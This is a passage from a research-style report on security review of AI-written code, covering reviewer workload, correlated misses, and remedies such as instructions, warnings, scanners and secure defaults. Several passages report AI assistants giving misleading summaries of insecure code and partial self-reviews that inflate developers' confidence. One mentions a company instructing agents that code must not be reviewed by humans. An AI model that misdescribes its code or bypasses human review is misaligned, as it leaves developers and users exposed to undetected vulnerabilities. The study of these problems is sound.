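
Adding a second reviewer can also make both people less careful. If the author catches 30% of vulnerabilities instead of 50% because a colleague will look at the code anyway, and the colleague also catches 30% because the author has presumably checked it, then 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% get through, about as many as if one person had caught half. Some reviewers do rely on others in this way, like the participant who expected a separate security assessment, but these experiments don't measure how much this lowers detection.

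### Would a shared assistant make people miss the same things?

Suppose an assistant writes a function that updates a profile, and summarizes the change as letting users edit their own profiles. But the function never checks whose profile it is editing. The author reads the summary and approves the change. The reviewer then asks the same assistant to explain the code, gets much the same summary, and approves it too. Both approvals depend on one mistaken description, and the reviewer might have been more suspicious without it.

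The overlap could be worse if the assistant also reviews the code. A model that leaves out a permission check because the request didn't mention it may also miss the omission when reviewing, since it has the same training and the same incomplete description. A different model might help, but it can have the same gap if it learned from similar code. A reviewer who works from the code, or who knows the rule that the request left out, is more independent than one who works from the assistant's explanation.

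A reviewer can miss the same things as the author even if they don't share an assistant. Nobody in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment added hostname verification, so if one of the developers had reviewed another's code, they would very likely have missed the omission too, although seeing someone else's code might remind a person of a check they forgot in their own. A reviewer who asked Copilot about the OAuth code would probably have got no help with the missing PKCE either.

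There are good reasons to expect authors and reviewers to miss some of the same vulnerabilities, but these studies don't measure how many. Braz and colleagues had participants review alone and didn't compare them with the people who wrote the code, and Mousavi and colleagues had no second reviewers. To measure the effect of a shared assistant, researchers would have to ask authors and reviewers to examine the same changes separately, give some pairs the same assistant and others different ones, and count the vulnerabilities that both members of each pair missed.

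### What happens to review when developers produce twice as much?

Even a capable reviewer needs time to read a change. In the second experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, and people who were interrupted for longer were less likely to find it. Careful people may simply take more time, so these correlations don't establish a cause, but they suggest that a heavier workload could reduce what reviewers catch.

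*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company before and after it adopted AI tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a change that a developer submits for others to review and merge. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers mainly used Cursor and Claude Code, and by the end of that period the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

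The company roughly reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at around half. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

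Because the volume tripled, human work increased, which these percentages don't show. The table converts them into counts, scaled so that the starting volume is 100 pull requests. The counts are rough because the starting percentages and starting volume may not come from exactly the same months.

| | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
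| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

By this estimate, people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. But approvals without comment nearly tripled, and the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. People still reviewed 68% of the pull requests, though often without comment, so *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) overstates the change when it cites what seems to be this company as a case where AI review largely replaced human review.

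A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read a simple change closely and found nothing to say, or may not have had time to read it. The company can't tell which by counting approvals.

### Is there evidence against a collapse of review?

He and colleagues found few signs that worse code was getting through. Developers' merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. Authors opened more bug fixes in the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled change, but they also opened more new features, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than mainly repairing their own mistakes.

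Reviewers didn't seem to approve AI-written code without scrutiny, either. Pull requests with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. After the June 2025 announcement, they also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a human had first reviewed them. Perhaps the label made reviewers more careful, or perhaps AI-written changes were harder to understand. The company didn't assign the label at random, so the data can't separate these explanations.

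These results are good evidence against a sudden drop in the quality of working software. They are much weaker evidence about security, since teams mostly revert changes that visibly break something. The researchers say that their measures miss defects and incidents. It is also slightly worrying that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times as high as without AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones in AI-written code, and the data don't show which.

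Automated review may have made up for the lost human attention. Suppose a reviewer who comments catches half of the vulnerabilities and one who approves silently catches a tenth. People would then have caught about 25% of all vulnerabilities at the start and 15% at the end. If an AI reviewer caught about one in six of the vulnerabilities in the code it read, independently of the people, the overall detection rate would be unchanged. That seems fairly achievable, but it assumes that the AI reviewer doesn't tend to miss the same vulnerabilities as people do, and He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools. Even with an unchanged detection rate, tripling the number of pull requests could triple the number of vulnerabilities that get through.

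The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so other companies may see a smaller increase in code and less pressure on reviewers. It kept up by sending fewer changes through careful review, and individual reviews did not get faster. Among merged pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase in code.

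Developers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Level Up!*, they say AI has made review more burdensome because pull requests are larger, more numerous and lower in quality, and authors don't take enough care with their own changes. They describe fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. They also say AI reviewers help with quality and speed, but survey respondents who used them didn't report less difficulty keeping up, possibly because teams that are already overwhelmed are more likely to adopt AI review. At least one company, StrongDM, has dropped the second human approval and tells its coding agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

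### Did Amazon require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes?

Amazon, by contrast, was reported in March 2026 to be tightening review of AI-assisted changes, though the company denies it. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's online shops, had reportedly written that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

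Amazon told Fortune that it doesn't require this, and that the meeting was a regular weekly review. It also said that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon added in its published correction that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

The internal documents are harder to dismiss. Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times both saw documents that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that someone deleted this before the meeting. Amazon's explanations of the one AI-related incident are also hard to reconcile. Its correction says the cause was unrelated to AI and blames a user error that the company's systems allowed to spread. But Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal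 wiki. The engineer's decision was therefore based on bad advice from an AI.

It isn't clear that the sign-off rule ever existed outside an email, and no results show whether it worked. The reports are also about outages, not vulnerabilities.

Even if Amazon did introduce the rule, seniority might not be the best way to choose a reviewer. Senior engineers may know more of a project's unwritten rules, but years of professional experience didn't significantly predict who found the vulnerabilities in either experiment by Braz and colleagues. People who said they actively consider vulnerabilities when they write code were more likely to find the flaws in the first experiment and the password in the log in the second. If this holds at work, a mid-level engineer with this habit could be a better second reviewer than a senior engineer without it, and would probably have more time to read the code.

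## What makes developers notice insecure AI-written code?

A remedy can make code more secure without making developers' confidence in it more accurate, or the reverse. For example, a library that protects passwords automatically makes code more secure even if the people writing it never think about security, while a warning may make a developer doubt a program without showing them how to fix it. Most studies of remedies measured the security of the code, and only a few also recorded what developers believed about it.

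### Telling developers that security matters

The simplest remedy is to ask for secure code. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students a working day to add registration and login to a social network. They told ten to store the passwords securely, and told the other ten that the study was about the usability of Java toolkits. All ten in the second group stored the passwords as plain text, which anyone with access to the database could read.

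Half of each group used a toolkit with ready-made code for secure password storage. The toolkit made no difference for the students who hadn't been told about security, because they had to choose to use that code.

In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues, 2021), seven of the ten students who had the instruction at least attempted a secure solution, compared with one of the ten who did not. The uninstructed students said they would have protected the passwords in a commercial product, but that is doubtful, since freelancers in a later study seldom did so without being asked, even when they believed they were working for a company.

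Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, repeated the task after AI assistants had become common. In early 2024 they randomly assigned 80 freelance developers to four groups of 20 that differed only in their instructions. All the developers were free to use AI, and 46 did. Raters scored each solution out of seven, giving points for measures such as salting the passwords and using a suitable hash function. A score of six met the industry standard.

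| Instructions | Average score of first submission | First submissions that met the industry standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 4 of 20 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 0 of 20 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 10 of 20 |
| Both | 3.3 | 9 of 20 |

Both groups that were asked for security did significantly better than both groups that weren't. Telling people to use AI as well didn't significantly weaken the effect. Asking for security in one sentence of the task description made a large difference, but about half of the people who were asked still fell short of the industry standard.

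Of the 40 people instructed to store the passwords securely, 31 said they would have done so anyway. But only six of the 40 people who didn't get the instruction hashed the passwords in their first submission. Since the researchers assigned the groups at random, most of those 31 probably wouldn't have stored the passwords securely without being told.

Forty-one people left the passwords readable in their first submission, so Yardim and colleagues asked them to secure the passwords. Thirty-five tried again, and 19 of these reached the industry standard. The six who declined had used Base64, which rewrites data in a different alphabet without any key. It turns *password* into `cGFzc3dvcmQ=`, and anyone can turn it back. Their answers suggest that they thought this already protected the passwords, so another reminder was of little use to them.

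Hallett and colleagues tested a more indirect reminder. They recruited 138 developers and asked 61 of them to write a specification, a description of how the code should behave, before writing code to store a password. This group averaged 1.03 points out of seven, compared with 0.47 for the others (p = 0.024). The improvement was small, and more than half of the group still scored zero. Many participants were confident in weak solutions, but when asked to explain their choices and consider possible attacks, some realised that their code might not be secure. This suggests that having to describe an attack can make developers' confidence more accurate, though the researchers didn't measure confidence before and after these questions.

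### Warnings about insecure suggestions

An instruction at the start can't tell a developer that a particular suggestion is insecure. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tested interventions that might alert developers to insecure suggestions. They gave 76 freelancers a password-storage task under four conditions. In three of these, participants had a ChatGPT lookalike that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5, an outdated hash function.

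The interventions were prompts to think about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and published guidelines on password storage. All of them improved awareness of security, and *From Preventive to Reactive* reports that the prompts and guidelines also reduced the use of insecure code. But 32% of the people who were warned still accepted a weak solution, mistakenly believing it was secure, and they often said they were confident in their choice.

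This experiment is unusual because it looked at both the code and developers' beliefs about it. The 32% shows that a warning can fail even when the problem is well known. It doesn't show how much the warnings helped, since that depends on how many people would have accepted the suggestion without one. An ignored warning also makes the developer's approval more misleading, because a colleague who sees that the developer was warned and went ahead could reasonably assume that they had looked into the problem.

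Screen recordings from a smaller study of 21 students by Yardim and colleagues show one student passing over good security advice. The student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords, and its answer mentioned bcrypt, a hash function designed for passwords, among several suggestions for making the program work. The student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt, and later said they had been unaware of security.

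Another student was told to store the passwords securely and tried to use bcrypt. When the library failed to import, the student told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible and asked how else to hash a password. The new code used a fast hash function without a salt and scored two points out of seven. The student had noticed the problem and received the right solution, but abandoned it for one that was easier to install.

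Eleven of the 21 students stressed the importance of checking an AI's answers, but only two checked every piece of code before using it.

### Asking the assistant to review its own code

A developer who can't find a vulnerability can ask the assistant to look for one, and tests without developers suggest that this often improves the code. *You still have to study* (2024) reports on 117 prompts to four assistants. Up to 65% of the code was insecure at first, but ChatGPT fixed most of the problems when the researchers just told it to make the code secure. For coding agents, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an experiment with 360 runs in which small changes to the prompt were the most effective way to reduce security problems. But the benefit depends on the model. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, one sentence asking for security helped GPT-5.6 Sol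 a lot and DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly at all.

After their experiment with real developers, in which no program was fully secure, Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 saved conversations with Copilot and added this message: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices."

On the secure-connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 programs that used an outdated encryption protocol or didn't specify a version. It also corrected the only program that accepted any certificate. But it added the missing hostname check in only 42% of cases, apparently eight of 19 programs. In five of the remaining 11, it recommended the check without adding it, and in the other six it apparently did neither.

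The OAuth programs improved less. Copilot advised developers to protect the application's secret and the tokens that give access to a user's account, but its suggestions for storing tokens were inadequate. It never mentioned three other mistakes: the programs didn't use PKCE, didn't verify Google's identity, and didn't include a "state" value, which prevents request forgery by tying Google's reply to the user's own request. Every OAuth program was still insecure by the reviewers' standard after the review.

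Two developers asked for a security check during the experiment. One told Copilot to act as a security expert, but its first answer still contained all three secure-connection mistakes. The code accepted any certificate, with a note that the developer should replace this part before real use. When the developer asked Copilot to double-check the code, it fixed the certificate problem. The other developer asked for a security review of a working OAuth program, received several recommendations, and ended the task without acting on any of them.

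A more specific question, such as whether the program verifies the hostname, might work better, but few developers would know to ask it.

### Can a partial repair make developers too confident?

Suppose Copilot reviews a program, updates the encryption protocol and explains the change. The developer sees that the review fixed a real problem, and may conclude that it was thorough and that anything it didn't mention is fine. If the hostname check is still missing, the developer is now more confident in a program that an attacker can exploit.

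This is a hypothesis, because Mousavi and colleagues ran the follow-up prompt themselves and no developer saw the revised code. The review could also have the opposite effect, because a developer who learns that their code had two serious mistakes may wonder what else is wrong.

The experiment gives an idea of how large the effect could be. With Copilot, 14 of the 22 developers called their connection code secure. At that rate, about 12 of the 19 in the saved conversations would have done so. Suppose the review convinces all 19.

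| Secure-connection programs | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0 | 8 at most |
| Called secure by the developer | 12 | 19 |
| Insecure but called secure | 12 | 11 or more |
| Insecure and doubted by the developer | 7 | 0 |

In this example, overconfidence across the group barely changes, because the number of secure programs rises by about as much as the number of confident developers. But nobody doubts the programs that are still insecure, so a developer's approval no longer helps distinguish them from the secure ones. The review is still worth having if it really secures eight programs, but a developer's confidence afterward is not independent evidence that it worked.

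On the OAuth task, the review didn't make any program fully secure, so any increase in confidence would have been unjustified.

### Scanners and ignored warnings

A scanner runs its rules on every change and can point to the line that needs attention, even if the developer hasn't thought to ask about it. But Mousavi and colleagues say that scanners for this kind of mistake raise many false alarms, miss many real problems, and often give generic advice that ignores the context. *From Preventive to Reactive* cites earlier research that says developers avoid such tools because they misinterpret the warnings, can't tell how serious a problem is, or find the tool awkward to fit into their work.

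False alarms waste developers' time even when they take every warning seriously. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are vulnerable, and a scanner flags six of them along with 18 of the 90 secure ones. Only one warning in four is correct. If each warning takes 20 minutes to investigate, the developer spends eight hours finding six vulnerabilities. After a few weeks, they may start dismissing half of the warnings unread, and would then find only about three of the six.

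A scan with no warnings can also mislead developers. In this example, the scanner raises no warning about 76 changes, four of which are vulnerable. The lack of a warning lowers the chance that a change is vulnerable from 10% to about 5%, which is useful but doesn't justify calling the code secure.

We have little direct evidence on how scanners affect people who use AI assistants. Jost and colleagues ran two scanners on the freelancers' programs, but only to check their own ratings, and Mousavi and colleagues tried one for the same purpose. Neither team showed participants the results, so we don't know whether warnings would have led them to fix their code or reports without warnings would have made them more confident.

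### Training and feedback

Mousavi and colleagues recommend security training, but the evidence for it is weak. In the Gemini experiment, 45 of the 159 freelancers had taken a security course or training. Only general programming experience, not security experience, was linked to more secure code, and a company can't provide years of programming experience through a course.

These studies compared people who already had different backgrounds, rather than training some developers and not others, so they don't show what a good course would achieve.

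General training might help less than hoped, partly because knowing about security didn't reliably lead to secure code in the password studies. In Naiakshina and colleagues' experiment with 20 students, some who understood security well didn't apply what they knew, while others with very little knowledge wrote secure solutions. Some of those who tried to protect the passwords failed because the methods they had learned were outdated. AI can weaken the link between knowledge and security further. Two students in Yardim and colleagues' study had never heard of salting but salted their passwords because ChatGPT's example did.

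Training could also increase confidence more than skill. The freelancers in Yardim and colleagues' study rated their knowledge of password storage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, yet about half showed misconceptions, such as using the username as a salt. A course that made people feel more knowledgeable without correcting these misconceptions would make their confidence less accurate.

Feedback on a real mistake can be much more specific. A bank's warnings about logging, for example, seem to have helped one of the reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study. The follow-up request to the freelancers was also feedback of a kind, and it led to much better code from most of them, but it failed with those who didn't believe they had made a mistake. Showing them their own users' passwords, decoded from Base64 in a second, would probably have been more convincing than asking them again to store the passwords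 securely. The researchers didn't test this, though it would be easy to do.

### Making the secure choice the default

Some remedies work even if the developer notices nothing. In Mousavi and colleagues' secure-connection task, only three of the 44 programs switched off Java's default certificate check, but all 44 lacked the hostname check, which Java leaves to the developer. The same people wrote both parts, so the difference can't be due to their skill or their attitude to AI. (The researchers had set up the machines to recognise the test server's certificate. Developers whose server isn't recognised have more reason to switch the check off.)

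A secure default also makes developers' confidence more accurate without changing it. If 31 of 44 developers believe that their connection is secure, and the default makes this true, those 31 are no longer overconfident. They may be right by luck, but their users are just as safe. But a library can't know the rules of a particular application, such as who may edit a profile, so its defaults can't enforce them.

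### What can an organisation require before approval?

An approval can rest on more than the developer's impression of the code if the organisation asks for specific evidence. Each requirement costs something.

| Requirement | What the approver gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The task states who may do what and which data must stay private | A standard to compare the code with | Someone has to know the rules and write them down |
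| Standard libraries for passwords, encryption and login | Fewer decisions to check | Setting up and updating them |
| A test that attempts each forbidden action | Proof that the program refused it | Writing and maintaining the tests |
| A fix or a written reason for every scanner warning | A record of why each warning was dismissed | Hours spent on false alarms |
| A note of what the developer checked and didn't check | A list of what still needs checking | A few minutes per change, and the risk of routine answers |
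| Occasional review of changes with known flaws | An estimate of how often the approver misses them | Reviewers' time and goodwill |

The first requirement has the best evidence, since a single sentence about security greatly improved password storage. It could also help with the mistakes coding agents handle worst, those where security depends on an unstated rule. The other requirements are reasonable, but these studies didn't test whether they make approvals of AI-written code more reliable.

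Tests that attempt an attack are probably the best way for developers to find out whether their confidence in the code is justified. For a function that updates profiles, the test could log in as user 123, try to change the profile of user 124, and pass only if the program refuses. If the function doesn't check permissions, the test fails, so the developer doesn't have to notice the omission. But somebody has to think of the attack first. If a coding agent writes both the function and its tests from a request that doesn't mention permissions, it may leave the permission check out of the function and the attack out of the tests. So a person who knows which profiles each user may change should decide what the tests must attempt, even if the agent writes them.

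Libraries have to be easy to install as well as secure, or developers will look for something simpler, as the student with bcrypt did. The company also has to keep them up to date, because one flaw in a shared library can affect every program that uses it.

Reviewing changes with known flaws is the only item in the table that measures the approver directly, but it takes a lot of work to do well. If a developer catches 10 of 20 planted flaws, their true detection rate could be from about 30% to 70%. The organisation also needs to include secure changes, since a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every flaw, and it must keep the planted flaws from reaching users.

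Few teams could do all of this for every change. They could save the most demanding checks for code that handles passwords, permissions, payments or uploaded files, and ask a second reviewer to look specifically for security problems there. But someone still has to recognise which changes belong in that group. Letting users edit their display name sounds like a routine feature, and a developer who doesn't think of permissions would probably skip the extra checks.
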